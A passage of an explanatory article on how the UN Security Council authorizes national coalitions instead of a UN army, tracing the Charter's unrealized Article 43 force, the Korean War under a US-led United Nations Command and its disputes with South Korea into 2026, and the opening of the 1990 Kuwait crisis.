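# Security Council authorization of national coalitions in place of a United Nations army

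## The force the UN Charter planned and the coalitions used instead

The United Nations has no army of its own. Its founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, called for member states to hold troops, ships and aircraft ready for the Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. States never supplied those forces. The Council has instead given willing states permission to fight, first in Korea in 1950 and then, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, through Resolution 678 of November 1990.

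Lawyers call this permission an authorization. It makes lawful a use of force between states that Article 2 of the Charter would otherwise forbid. The mandate is the set of purposes, powers and limits that the Council writes into the authorization. Delegated enforcement is military action that the Council permits and national forces carry out under national command. States choose whether to join the coalition, and usually one lead state commands the operation and supplies most of the forces. Anyone who wants to back an international agreement on artificial intelligence with military force would also have to settle who fights and on whose orders.

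### The Council and the veto

The Security Council has fifteen members. Article 23 of the United Nations Charter gives permanent seats to five of them: China, France, Russia (before 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. When the Council made its decisions on Korea, it had eleven members, six of them elected, and it stayed that size until a Charter amendment took effect in 1965.

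Security Council decisions on anything but procedure need nine votes in favor (seven before 1965), and any of the five permanent members can veto them by voting against. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but can accept it may abstain, and under the rule in the United Nations' *Voting System*, the draft still passes if it has nine votes. Authorizations of force have passed that way. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US draft, backed by eleven members, to keep UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran for another year (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

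The five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026): 156 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 22 by China and 18 by France. Neither France nor the United Kingdom had cast one since 1990.

The great powers would not join the United Nations without a veto. *Living with the Veto* (Security Council Report, 2026) traces the veto to the Yalta Conference of February 1945, where the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the voting formula. At the founding conference in San Francisco, smaller states objected that it violated the equality of sovereign states. The sponsoring powers answered that they could not be expected to accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation,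 told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. Enforcement might also involve the great powers' own troops, and each wanted to be able to refuse.

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but a permanent member can still veto enforcement action against itself. The legal scholar Johnstone points out in *Revitalising UN Collective Security* that the Council will therefore never authorize military action against any of the five. In practice, the veto also protects states friendly to them. Security Council Report found that the United States has most often used its veto to block decisions it thought harmful to Israel. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which under Article 108 cannot take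 effect until all five have ratified it.

### The Charter's design, article by article

Chapter VII of the UN Charter, Articles 39 to 51, empowers the Security Council to order sanctions and military action.

Under Article 39, the Council must find a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" before it can recommend a response or decide on one. In Article 25, members promise to carry out the Council's decisions, but not its recommendations. For Korea in 1950, the Council only recommended a response. Council members have read "threat" broadly. They have applied it to civil wars, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*.

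Article 41 covers measures short of force, mostly sanctions. The Council can tell members to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with a state. Article 42 allows force when the Council considers that these measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so the Council need not try them first. This can include blockades and other operations by members' air, sea or land forces.

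Those forces were to come through Article 43. All members undertook to make troops, assistance and facilities available on the Council's call, but only "in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". The agreements would set the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and their general location, and each state would ratify its own agreement under its constitution. Until a state had done so, its undertaking did not oblige it to provide anything specific. Under Article 44, before the Council called on a state outside the Council for troops, it had to invite that state to take part in the decisions about their use.

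Under Articles 46 and 47, the Council would make its military plans with the help of a Military Staff Committee, composed of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. The committee would be responsible, under the Council, for the "strategic direction" of the forces. Strategic direction falls short of command in the field, and the drafters wrote only that questions of command "shall be worked out subsequently".

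Article 48 lets the Council decide whether all members or only some of them will carry out its decisions, which later gave coalitions a legal basis. Article 51 separately preserves the right of individual and collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. A state under attack and the states that come to its aid do not need a Council vote, but they must report their actions to the Council at once.

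Under Article 106, in the Charter's chapter on transitional arrangements, five powers were to consult on joint action on the organization's behalf until enough Article 43 agreements were in force. They were France and the four signatories of a 1943 declaration in Moscow (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States). The founders expected the great powers to act together for everyone in the early years.

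No state ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Council set the Military Staff Committee to work in February 1946, and the committee reported on 30 April 1947 with 41 draft articles, many of them in rival versions. According to *Article 43*, the United Nations' own record of practice, the talks broke down over draft article 11, which covered what the permanent members would contribute. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted contributions of comparable overall size, with each power providing a different mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in both size and composition, with exceptions only by special decision, which would in effect have limited each power to what the weakest of the five could match. The five powers also disagreed about where the troops would be based and how soon they would go home. The Council last discussed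 the report on 15 July 1947, but the item stayed on its list of pending business until 1997, according to a later United Nations record. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali's 1992 proposal to start negotiations produced no agreement.

### How authorization filled the gap

The Council could still use Article 42 without the agreements. *Collective Security* (2013), by the international lawyers de Wet and Wood, describes how it authorized "able and willing" states to act on its behalf. On their reading, Article 42 allows the Council to use force and Article 48 allows it to leave the action to some members, though other lawyers have treated Resolution 678 as based on self-defense instead. The Council seldom names an article. It usually writes that it is "acting under Chapter VII" and authorizes "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", the standard wording for permission to use force.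 According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), the Council doesn't have to mention Chapter VII either, as long as it is using its powers under that chapter.

An authorization allows states to use force but does not require them to. Since no agreements to supply the Council with troops exist, no state is obliged to provide them, and the United Nations has to negotiate for them each time. Besides nine votes, the Council therefore needs at least one state that is able and willing to fight. A strong state has bargaining power before the drafting starts, because it can decline a mandate it dislikes and the Council may have nobody else to ask.

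For most of the Cold War, Council authorization was hard to obtain. The Soviet Union had been absent when the Council acted on Korea, but after it returned, it could veto any similar action. De Wet and Wood count one exception before 1990, an April 1966 resolution to enforce an oil embargo against the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe.

### Four kinds of force

Writers on the UN have used "UN force" for quite different arrangements. Reformers have proposed several versions of a standing UN army that would answer directly to the Council, particularly in the 1990s, but the Charter's plan was more modest. In the draft articles that the Council provisionally adopted in 1947, the troops were ordinary national units, under the exclusive command of their own states until the Council called on them. The Council would then control them, and the Military Staff Committee would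 provide strategic direction. Even then, authority would have been divided between the Council and the contributing states. Each state would still appoint its contingent's commander, apply its own military discipline and keep its troops supplied, and the commander could communicate with his own government "on all matters".

The Charter does not mention peacekeepers, the soldiers and police in blue helmets. The UN improvised them during the Cold War, and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld placed them in "Chapter VI-and-a-half", between the Charter's chapters on peaceful settlement and enforcement. Johnstone notes that the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1962. According to UN Peacekeeping, states volunteer the troops and a UN commander directs them in the field. Every member state is legally required to pay a set share of the cost.

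That duty has been a weak guarantee. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* put the 2026 shortfall at about $2.07 billion, against a peacekeeping budget of $5.26 billion. The two largest contributors, both permanent members of the Council, caused it by paying late and not in full. Missions were closing protection sites and giving up field presence even though the Council had not changed their mandates. A state can therefore vote for a mission and later shrink it, without another vote, by withholding or delaying payment.

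The members of an authorized coalition pay for the operation, sometimes with help from allies, and their own officers command the troops. The Council sets the mandate and may ask for reports, but it does not command the troops. The lead state can stop whenever it chooses, but stopping is harder for the Council. The Council can include a sunset clause, which ends the authorization on a set date unless the Council renews it. Without one, ending the authorization takes a new decision, which any permanent member can block with what lawyers call a reverse veto.

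States acting in collective self-defense may look exactly like such a coalition on the ground, with the same lead state and chain of command, but they act at the request of the attacked state and don't need the Council's authorization. The attacked state's partners decide whether to help, and the law limits them to what the defense requires, whereas the Council can authorize wider aims. Johnstone argues that Russia's veto did not prevent a stronger military response to its invasion of Ukraine, since the United States and its allies could have mounted a full-scale defense of the country under Article 51.

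| Arrangement | Who decides | Who commands | Who pays | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN army on the Article 43 plan (never formed) | The Council | National commanders, under the Military Staff Committee's strategic direction; overall command left open | Each state supplies its own contingent, under the 1947 draft | The Council |
| Peacekeepers | Usually the Council; states volunteer troops | A UN commander | All members, by set shares | The Council; in practice also states that withdraw troops or money |
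| Authorized coalition | The Council permits; each state chooses whether to join | The lead state | The participating states and their donors | The lead state; the Council through a sunset clause or a new decision, subject to the veto |
| Collective self-defense | The attacked state and its partners | Those states | Those states | Those states; the Council by taking over, subject to the veto |

### Control, accountability and dominance

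Three questions apply to every force from Korea onward.

The body with formal authority over a military operation may not be the one that chooses the war aims, picks the targets and decides when to stop. Drift is the movement of these decisions from the body that gives a mandate to the states that carry it out. Signs of drift can be found in how precisely the Council worded the aims, what the lead state reported back and how soon, and whether the Council had any usable way to end the operation.

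If a coalition aircraft hits a shelter full of civilians, the survivors need to know whom to hold responsible. Lawyers settle this by attribution, the rule that decides whether an act counts as that of a state or of an international organization. The rule is hard to apply when the Security Council delegates enforcement to a coalition, because the UN gives the permission and a national government gives the orders, so each can blame the other.

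*The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* (2009) raises the problem that states contributing to an authorized force can be accused of pursuing national interests under a collective label. The force the Charter planned also favored the great powers. Their chiefs of staff would have directed it, and under the 1947 draft they were to supply "the major portion" of the troops at first. But that plan required the five permanent members to keep working together for as long as the force was in the field. An authorization requires them only to agree or abstain when the Council votes, and one of them may then run the war.

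## Korea, 1950 to 1953: a United States command under the UN flag

North Korean troops invaded South Korea across the 38th parallel on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union and the United States had divided their occupation zones along that line in 1945, and by the end of 1948 rival governments ruled the two sides. The UN General Assembly had recognized only the southern one. Within two weeks of the invasion, the Security Council had called for a ceasefire, recommended military help for the South and asked members to place that help under US command. After that, the Council had almost no part in running the war, which lasted three years.

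### Three resolutions in two weeks

The Soviet Union could have vetoed all three resolutions, but its ambassador, Jakov Malik, was absent. The Soviet delegation had stayed away since January because the Nationalist government still held China's seat, though it had lost the civil war to Mao Zedong's Communists and retreated to Taiwan. *Chief Administrator or Political ‘Moderator’* (Barnes 2019) recounts a shared car ride in which the first UN Secretary-General, the Norwegian Trygve Lie, asked Malik to come to UN headquarters and take his seat, but Malik refused and got out of the car.

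The Council passed Resolution 82 on the day of the invasion, by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining. It found a "breach of the peace", called on North Korea to stop fighting and withdraw to the 38th parallel, and asked members to give the UN "every assistance" in carrying out the resolution. The text did not explicitly mention force.

North Korea kept advancing, and on 27 June the Council passed Resolution 83. The resolution "recommends" that members give South Korea the help it needs to drive back the invaders and "restore international peace and security in the area" (UN Security Council, 1950). Seven members voted in favor, the minimum needed to pass it at the time. Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part in the vote.

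President Harry Truman had already ordered US air and naval forces to help the South. The Department of State Bulletin (1950) nonetheless claimed on 10 July that everything the United States had done to restore peace in Korea had been "under the aegis of the United Nations". The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was more careful, telling Parliament that the first US help had been collective self-defense and that the resolution justified the help from 27 June.

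Resolution 84 followed on 7 July, again with seven votes. Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstained. The Council recommended that members make their forces available to "a unified command under the United States of America". It requested the United States to choose the commander and to report "as appropriate", and it authorized the command to fly the UN flag beside the national flags "at its discretion". The use of the flag is the only thing the Council "authorizes" in all three texts, and everything it wrote about the fighting is a recommendation or a request.

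That wording let states stay out and left the United States almost free to fight as it chose. The Council set no limits on weapons or territory, no schedule for reports and no end date. In *The Korean War*, the international lawyer White counts 59 reports sent by the United States over the course of the war, and dates the end of the Council's meaningful direction to Resolution 84 itself.

Malik returned on 1 August, when the Soviet Union began its month as president of the Council. He first ruled that the Nationalist delegate did not represent China, and the other members overruled him by eight votes to three, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1951). The Soviet Union could now block any new resolution on Korea, but it could not repeal the earlier ones because the United States also had a veto.

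The Soviet Union attacked the legality of the Council's Korea resolutions. The Charter required the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, and only three of the five had been present if the Nationalists did not count as China. The UN's legal department had already advised Secretary-General Trygve Lie that an absence counted as an abstention, which the Council did not treat as a veto. Most lawyers have agreed. North Korea's UN mission still rejected that reading in its *Letter dated 13 October 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998).

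### Lie's committee

The United States wrote Resolution 84 but did not want to introduce it. On 4 July, Secretary of State Dean Acheson telegraphed a draft to his delegation and suggested that "some other friendly member" put it forward, since it placed the United States in charge (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the United States Mission*). Britain and France sponsored the resolution together, as a British minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1950).

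Lie had wanted the resolution to do more. In a memorandum he dated to 3 July, he asked the United States to direct the forces, but also proposed a Committee on Coordination of Assistance for Korea, made up of the states that were helping. The committee would coordinate their offers and give the UN a continuing part in supervising the operation. Barnes writes that Lie aimed to keep the UN "in the picture" and stop Washington from dominating completely. Britain, France and Norway apparently liked the idea, according to the Italian military history collection *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*.

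The Truman administration rejected Lie's proposal for a committee because it did not want to share responsibility or have anything between Washington and its commander in the field. Acheson's telegram did, however, include two optional paragraphs at the end of the draft resolution that would have set up a committee of the Council. The delegation could use them if "strong pressure" developed, to "stave off less desirable proposals". As Acheson understood it, Lie wanted the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India and Norway as members. Acheson preferred Cuba to Norway. Lie eventually dropped the proposal, and the Council adopted the resolution without a committee.

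Lie later called this a missed opportunity to shape a kind of police action that one state could not dominate. White also thinks a supervising commission of states was the obvious answer once the Charter's Military Staff Committee could not be used. But Lie's plan left the direction of the forces with the United States, and several likely members were close US allies. A committee could have made Washington explain itself before it acted and let the smaller contributors object together, but it could hardly have stopped a military operation.

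The United States needed other states more for political cover than for their troops. In July 1950, US diplomats told Secretary-General Trygve Lie that congressional support for the UN would suffer if Americans seemed to be fighting alone, so he agreed to send the appeal for ground troops under his own name. The British and French governments complained that nobody had consulted them. The replies disappointed Lie, and most of the offers were token. When he suggested international brigades of volunteers, the Truman administration refused because they would have required a controversial act of Congress.

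### The chain of command and the forces

Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur commander on 8 July. MacArthur already ran the occupation of Japan and the US Far East Command from Tokyo. On 24 July he established the United Nations Command and gave most of his existing staff similar posts in it. Creamer writes in *The United Nations Command and the Sending States* that the Far East Command fought the war under a new title.

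The president sent MacArthur orders through the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services. The Department of the Army managed the Command for the Joint Chiefs. MacArthur's reports went back through the same chain, then to the State Department and the US delegation in New York. He had no direct channel to the UN, so the Council heard from him only what Washington passed on. On 31 July, the Council expanded the Command's role further with Resolution 85, which asked the Command to decide what relief Korean civilians needed.

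Allied governments could each have at most three representatives in a liaison section at headquarters, according to Defense Media Network's *The Coalition War*. The staff stayed distinctly American until the summer of 1952, two years into the war, when a British general became deputy chief of staff for operations.

South Korea was not a UN member, so Resolution 84 did not apply to its troops. In a letter on 14 July, President Syngman Rhee gave MacArthur command of them for as long as the hostilities lasted. Creamer believes that a translation error and Rhee's military inexperience made the transfer broader than he intended. Rhee confirmed the transfer in an order to his army chief a week later, and it remained in effect for the rest of the war.

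White gives the following shares for December 1951, taken from a study published soon after the war. The last row is the remainder, which came from the other contributors.

| Share of the force, December 1951 | Ground | Naval | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.32% | 85.89% | 93.38% |
| South Korea | 40.10% | 7.45% | 5.65% |
| All other states | 9.58% | 6.66% | 0.97% |

The South Korean army had grown a great deal by the armistice in July 1953. Creamer's figures add up to about 933,000 troops, of whom 590,911 were South Korean and 302,483 American. The other fifteen states together supplied about 4 percent of the total, including 14,198 troops from the United Kingdom, 6,146 from Canada, 5,453 from Turkey and 44 from Luxembourg. Rhee would have had the strongest claim to command if it had depended on troop numbers, but the United States had nearly all the aircraft and most of the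 ships, and no other state could have taken its place.

Responsibility for the force was less clear on paper than in practice. It flew the UN flag, but governments with a complaint blamed the United States. On 30 November 1950, a Chinese representative in the Council accused US aircraft of violating Chinese airspace two hundred times in three months and asked the US ambassador, "Is this not aggression?" After US jets attacked a Soviet airfield by mistake in October 1950, the US government expressed regret and offered to pay for the damage.

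### Into North Korea and toward China

By September 1950 the North Koreans had pushed the coalition back to the area around the southern port of Pusan. MacArthur landed troops behind their lines at Inchon on 15 September, and the northern army retreated toward the 38th parallel. In Resolution 82, the Security Council had called on North Korea to withdraw to that line. Whether the coalition could cross it depended on how one read the phrase in Resolution 83 about restoring peace "in the area".

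The Truman administration decided to cross the 38th parallel. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that he could operate in the North as long as no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered or threatened to. South Korean troops had crossed the parallel by the start of October, before the General Assembly voted.

The United States still wanted a vote, but the Soviet Union had returned to the Security Council and could veto a resolution there, so the vote had to come from the General Assembly. Britain introduced the draft resolution, and its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that the UN could not "be content with restoring the status quo". The Assembly adopted it on 7 October as Resolution 376(V), by 47 votes to 5 with 7 abstentions. It recommended "all appropriate steps" for stability throughout Korea and elections for a single government. It also recommended that UN forces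 stay in any part of the country only as long as these aims required.

That clause implied that the forces could go anywhere in Korea, though it looks like a restriction, so the Assembly never had to vote on an explicit instruction to invade the North. A US State Department record of a discussion with the diplomat Dean Rusk describes the language as "particularly clever" and credits it to the British Solicitor-General.

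Lie instead proposed a ceasefire at the parallel, the demilitarization of the North and elections under UN supervision, with an invasion only if North Korea refused. The Americans ignored his plan, and Barnes notes that Lie didn't push it very hard because he shared their confidence. India warned that China would intervene if the coalition crossed the parallel. The Soviet bloc called for an end to all foreign interference but lost the vote.

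White has little doubt that US-led forces would have gone north without Resolution 376(V). The Assembly could therefore change how legitimate the advance looked, and perhaps how other governments felt about taking part, but probably not whether it happened. Britain also wanted the advance, so it did not hold the United States back. The resolution also set up a seven-state commission for Korea, with an interim committee in New York to "consult with and advise" the Command until the commission arrived. Five of the seven states had troops in the war. The committee was fairly close to what Lie had asked for in July, but it was created after the decision to go north and could only advise.

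MacArthur was more responsible for the advance toward China. His instructions were to use only South Korean troops in the provinces along the Chinese and Soviet borders, but on 24 October he lifted that restriction on his own authority. The Joint Chiefs asked him why, then let his order stand. In November Britain proposed a demilitarized buffer zone south of the frontier, but MacArthur refused to consider it.

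On 10 October China's foreign ministry warned that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". According to the Chinese commander in Korea, Mao told his party's leaders that China had to help an ally, and that US forces on the border would be a constant threat to the new Communist state. On 24 October Truman told the General Assembly that the UN's members had "successfully" crushed the aggressors. Chinese troops entered the fighting the next day. By late November they numbered about 200,000, and their offensive forced the coalition to retreat.

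A draft resolution put before the Council on 10 November called on China to withdraw and promised to keep the Chinese frontier "inviolate". The Soviet Union vetoed it on 30 November, when it was already far too late for the promise to reassure anyone. Also in November, Washington asked several allied governments whether US pilots could chase enemy aircraft across the Chinese border into Manchuria. They objected, and the United States gave up the idea.

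### Atomic weapons and MacArthur's dismissal

On 30 November Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb in Korea was under "active consideration". The White House quickly added that only the president could authorize it. Attlee flew to Washington within days. His government had troops in Korea and feared that a wider war in Asia would leave western Europe undefended.

Attlee did not get a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. In the communiqué of 8 December, Truman said he hoped nobody would ever need to use it and that he wanted to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation. Acheson had made sure that the text promised only to inform Attlee, a weaker commitment than consulting him. The UN had no say because the Council's resolutions did not deal with weapons.

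The United States never used the atomic bomb in Korea, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to its allies. US planners also held back because good targets were scarce and they wanted to save their small stockpile for a possible war with the Soviet Union. During Attlee's visit, the two governments confirmed that they would rather negotiate than fight a general war with China, and allied alarm made it harder for Truman to change his mind. The allies thus had real influence through calls and visits, although they had no right to decide.

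MacArthur wanted to take the war to China. In March 1951 the State Department was consulting the contributing governments about a presidential statement that would offer talks. On 24 March, MacArthur issued a statement threatening China with an expanded war, and Truman had to shelve the offer. A letter from MacArthur criticizing the policy of limited war then became public in Congress. Truman dismissed him on 11 April, with the agreement of the Joint Chiefs, and replaced him with General Matthew Ridgway.

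Several allied governments were relieved when Truman dismissed MacArthur, and Britain had complained about the general for months. But neither the allies nor the Security Council had a vote on the decision. Resolution 84 had asked the United States to designate the commander, so Truman could replace the head of a UN-flagged army as he would any other American general. His main reason was that MacArthur had defied him, which would have been a problem even if the United States had been fighting without allies.

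### The armistice

By then the General Assembly had taken over the UN's side of the war. United Nations University's *Origin of Uniting for Peace* (2024) recounts that on 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, by 52 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions, which lets it recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto blocks the Council. The Council removed Korea from its agenda on 31 January 1951, and the next day the Assembly found that China had "engaged in aggression". Lawyers disagree about whether the Assembly was merely ratifying what the Council had already decided or recommending something further, according to United Nations University's *Korea Peninsula (1950–1951)* (2024).

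The Truman administration had pushed for that finding and had not been eager for a ceasefire beforehand. In December 1950 Lie met a Chinese envoy, General Wu Hsiu-chan, nine times in New York to explore terms, while a three-man Assembly committee worked on the same problem. The talks collapsed when China asked for a UN seat, sovereignty over Taiwan and the withdrawal of foreign troops from Korea before it would negotiate.

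The front settled near the 38th parallel in the spring of 1951. In June, Lie suggested that the field commanders negotiate a military armistice with no political conditions. Malik accepted much the same idea in a radio broadcast soon afterward, and Lie took the credit in his memoirs. Barnes thinks he exaggerated, since the US and Soviet governments had already been working toward talks for two months. Still, the suggestion gave both sides a way to start talks without appearing to sue for peace.

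Talks began in July 1951 and lasted two years, largely because the two sides could not agree on whether prisoners had to go home against their will. US officers negotiated on instructions from Washington. The Council received reports but otherwise "played no role whatever", according to the political scientist Leland Goodrich, whom White quotes. The Assembly had more effect. In December 1952 it adopted an Indian plan under which a commission of neutral states would handle the prisoners' return. Acheson disliked the first version, but Britain and Canada backed India, and the United States voted for an amended text. The 1953 agreement on prisoners was broadly similar. Other states probably changed US policy more on this decision than on any other large decision in the war.

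The commanders of the UN Command and of the North Korean and Chinese forces signed the armistice on 27 July 1953. South Korea did not sign. The agreement created a demilitarized zone that extends two kilometers on either side of a Military Demarcation Line. It also set up a commission of ten officers, five from each side, to supervise the armistice. The Assembly called for a peace conference within three months, but the parties have still not concluded a peace treaty.

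### A UN action or a US war

Most lawyers have treated Korea as a UN action, and the participating governments described it that way at the time. Australia regarded all the operations in Korea as "conducted under the Security Council", and the General Assembly declared in August 1953 that the first collective military measures taken at the UN's call had succeeded. In 1964 the British lawyer Derek Bowett argued that the Council, the Assembly, the contributing states and even China had seen the troops as UN forces, so US dominance did not affect the troops' legal character. His claim about China seems to go too far, since its representative had told the Council that the United States was usurping the UN's name.

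The prominent legal theorist Hans Kelsen also concluded that Korea was a UN police action, but on narrower grounds. He held that without agreements to supply it with troops, the Council could not order military action but could still recommend it under Article 39.

Others see a US war with UN approval. The American lawyer Eugene Rostow wrote in 1991 that national forces had carried out "a mission of collective self-defense under American direction", whatever flags they flew. The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten argues that the United States came to the aid of a recognized government at its request. John Quigley argued that Article 42 requires the Council to direct the action, set the objectives and decide when to stop, so the Council broke the Charter by giving up control. Even so, he thought the Council came closer to meeting its duty in Korea than with Resolution 678 forty years later.

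The self-defense reading fits June 1950 well but October poorly, because defending South Korea did not require a new government for the whole peninsula, and the states that wanted one went to the Assembly for support. The UN reading better explains why the force was lawful, and most of the states involved believed it, but it doesn't explain who ran the war. Washington ran it, and took its allies' advice when they objected strongly and it had little to lose by listening.

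Goodrich accepted the legal case but warned that without continuous guidance, collective action could turn into "a private or at least a coalition war". The Council handed over control of operations in a single vote on 7 July 1950, rather than losing it gradually. The war's aim later changed from repelling an attack to unifying Korea, and then to a ceasefire near the original line, and the Council approved neither change.

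### The Command since 1953

The UN Command still exists, more than seventy years after the fighting stopped. Most of the contributing states had taken their combat troops home by the end of 1956. In 1975 the General Assembly called for the Command's dissolution. North Korea's UN mission reminded the Council of this in its *Letter dated 22 September 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (1994). A new US–South Korean headquarters, the Combined Forces Command, took over the defense of the South in 1978, while the UN Command kept responsibility for the armistice.

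In June 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote to North Korea's foreign minister that the Council had only recommended a command under US authority and had not created it as "a subsidiary organ under its control". Dissolving the Command was therefore a matter for the United States. DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, took the same position in 2018 in *Security Council Briefing on Non-Proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea*. She told the Council that the Command was not a UN body, that the UN did not command or fund it, and that it did not report to the Secretariat.

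North Korea had made much the same factual points in 1998, when it complained that the UN had no political, military or financial control over the Command. It wanted the Security Council to disown the Command. The UN has only disclaimed responsibility for it, leaving the Command's name and flag unchanged.

According to its *UNC FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)*, the United Nations Command has "a United Nations mandate" but operates under the US secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It investigates breaches of the armistice, talks to the North Korean army and decides who may enter the southern half of the DMZ. It has eighteen member states. Its commander, the US general Xavier Brunson, also leads US Forces Korea and the Combined Forces Command.

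The UN Command's powers over the DMZ have led to a series of disputes with South Korea. Late in 2025, lawmakers from the ruling Democratic Party proposed a bill to give the government more freedom to approve civilian visits (Bahk, 2026, *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity*). The Command replied in a rare public statement that it had "exclusive authority" over access. In July 2026, the Unification Ministry, which had supported the bill, gave the Command an award. Seoul Shinmun's *통일부, ‘DMZ 갈등’ 유엔사 포상 수여…화해 돌파구 될까* (2026) took this as a sign that the two were reconciling.

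The Command and South Korea had also disagreed the month before, over North Korean fences that stood as close as 80 meters to the demarcation line. South Korea's defense ministry called the fences a clear violation of the armistice. The Command said publicly that fences and road repairs were lawful if they stayed north of the line and brought in no heavy weapons, and that South Korea had more than 36 similar projects on its own side. A US-directed command was thus overruling the South Korean government on what North Korea could lawfully do at its border.

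On 21 September 2026 a mine seriously injured three South Korean soldiers south of the demarcation line. This time the UN Command and South Korea agreed that North Korea had broken the armistice, according to *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology* (Bahk, 2026). The Command would not say whether it planned to take the case to the UN. Sources familiar with the matter said it had no obligation to, according to *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps* (Yi, 2026). The Command had reported North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, and the US government had asked the UN to circulate that report. South Korea's foreign minister was separately considering a letter to the president of the Security Council. Resolution 84 asks the United States for reports "as appropriate", which still left the United States to decide whether to report the mine blast.

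The worst dispute came in October, when Brunson told a seminar in Washington that, from the Command's perspective, South Korea begins at the southern fence of the DMZ. South Korean territory extends north of that fence to the demarcation line and includes an inhabited village between the two. Seoul raised the matter with Washington (Bahk, 2026, *S. Korea conveys concerns to US over USFK commander's DMZ remarks*), and the ruling party demanded a public apology (The Dong-Ilbo, 2026, *South Korea demands apology for Brunson's remarks*). The Command answered that its responsibilities were "military and administrative" and did not affect South Korea's sovereignty.

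Brunson had also suggested at the seminar that South Korea might have to wait longer for wartime control of its own troops. Rhee had signed that control away in 1950, and the Combined Forces Command now holds it. Seoul wants it back by 2028 and accused the Americans of "shifting goalposts", according to *DMZ dispute exposes deeper fault lines in US-South Korea alliance* (Teo, 2026). On 2 December Brunson defended the UN Command at a forum in Seoul, calling it a living legal body and not a relic for a Cold War museum, according to *첫 서울시 안보포럼 참석 브런슨* (오, 2026).

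## Kuwait, 1990 and 1991: Resolution 678 and the war it allowed

Iraqi troops crossed into Kuwait soon after midnight on 2 August 1990 and overran the country within two days. On 8 August Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, annexed it. The Soviet Union did not boycott the Security Council this time. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted good relations with the West and needed money, and he turned against Iraq, which the Soviet Union had armed for years. By the end of November the Council had adopted twelve resolutions on the crisis. In the last, Resolution 678, it authorized a coalition led by the United States to go to war.

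### The embargo and the warships

The Council adopted Resolution 660 on the day of the invasion, by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not voting. It condemned the invasion, demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally to its positions of 1 August, and called on the two countries to negotiate. On 6 August, the Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned nearly all trade with Iraq and with occupied Kuwait. Cuba and Yemen abstained. The Council also affirmed, in the resolution's preamble, the right of individual and collective self-defense in response to the Iraqi attack. The American lawyer Oscar Schachter wrote in *United Nations Law in the Gulf Conflict* (1991) that no earlier Council resolution had recognized collective self-defense in a particular situation.

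At the request of Kuwait's exiled government, the United States and Britain prepared to enforce the embargo at sea by intercepting ships, citing self-defense under Article 51. Several other governments and the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, thought a blockade needed a Council decision.

The Council settled the matter on 25 August with Resolution 665, on which Cuba and Yemen again abstained. The resolution called on states with warships in the area to halt and inspect shipping under the Council's authority, using "such measures commensurate to the specific circumstances as may be necessary". It also asked them to report and to coordinate through the Military Staff Committee "as appropriate". The Soviet Union had wanted a role for the committee, which had done almost nothing since 1947. The phrase "as appropriate" left the choice to the navies, which coordinated among themselves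 without direction from the committee.

Resolution 665 became the model for Resolution 678. In Resolution 665, the Council named no lead state, described the participants only as states cooperating with Kuwait's government, and left their ships under national command.

While the embargo was still new, Pérez de Cuéllar told a German magazine that the Council would have to "wait a little" to see whether it worked. If it failed, he thought military action with the Council's approval "would be perfectly legitimate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Chief*. On 8 November, without asking the Council, President George H. W. Bush ordered a near doubling of US forces in the Gulf, which would give him enough troops to attack. Later that month Admiral William Crowe, until recently the highest-ranking US officer, urged senators to give the embargo a year or more.

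Cleveland (2012), in *Storming the Security Council*, considers four options open to Bush: acting outside the UN, relying on Article 51, requesting a resolution and using the Military Staff Committee. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, thought Article 51 was enough. But many of the governments that supported action needed UN approval for domestic political reasons, and Schachter thought this approval was probably decisive in winning over the US Congress. At a panel of the International Peace Institute (2011), a speaker recalled that war planners in Washington had expected to win approval more easily at the UN than in Congress. As they expected, Congress was hard to win over. It authorized the war on 12 January 1991, six weeks after the Council did, and the Senate vote was only 52 to 47.

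### The text, clause by clause

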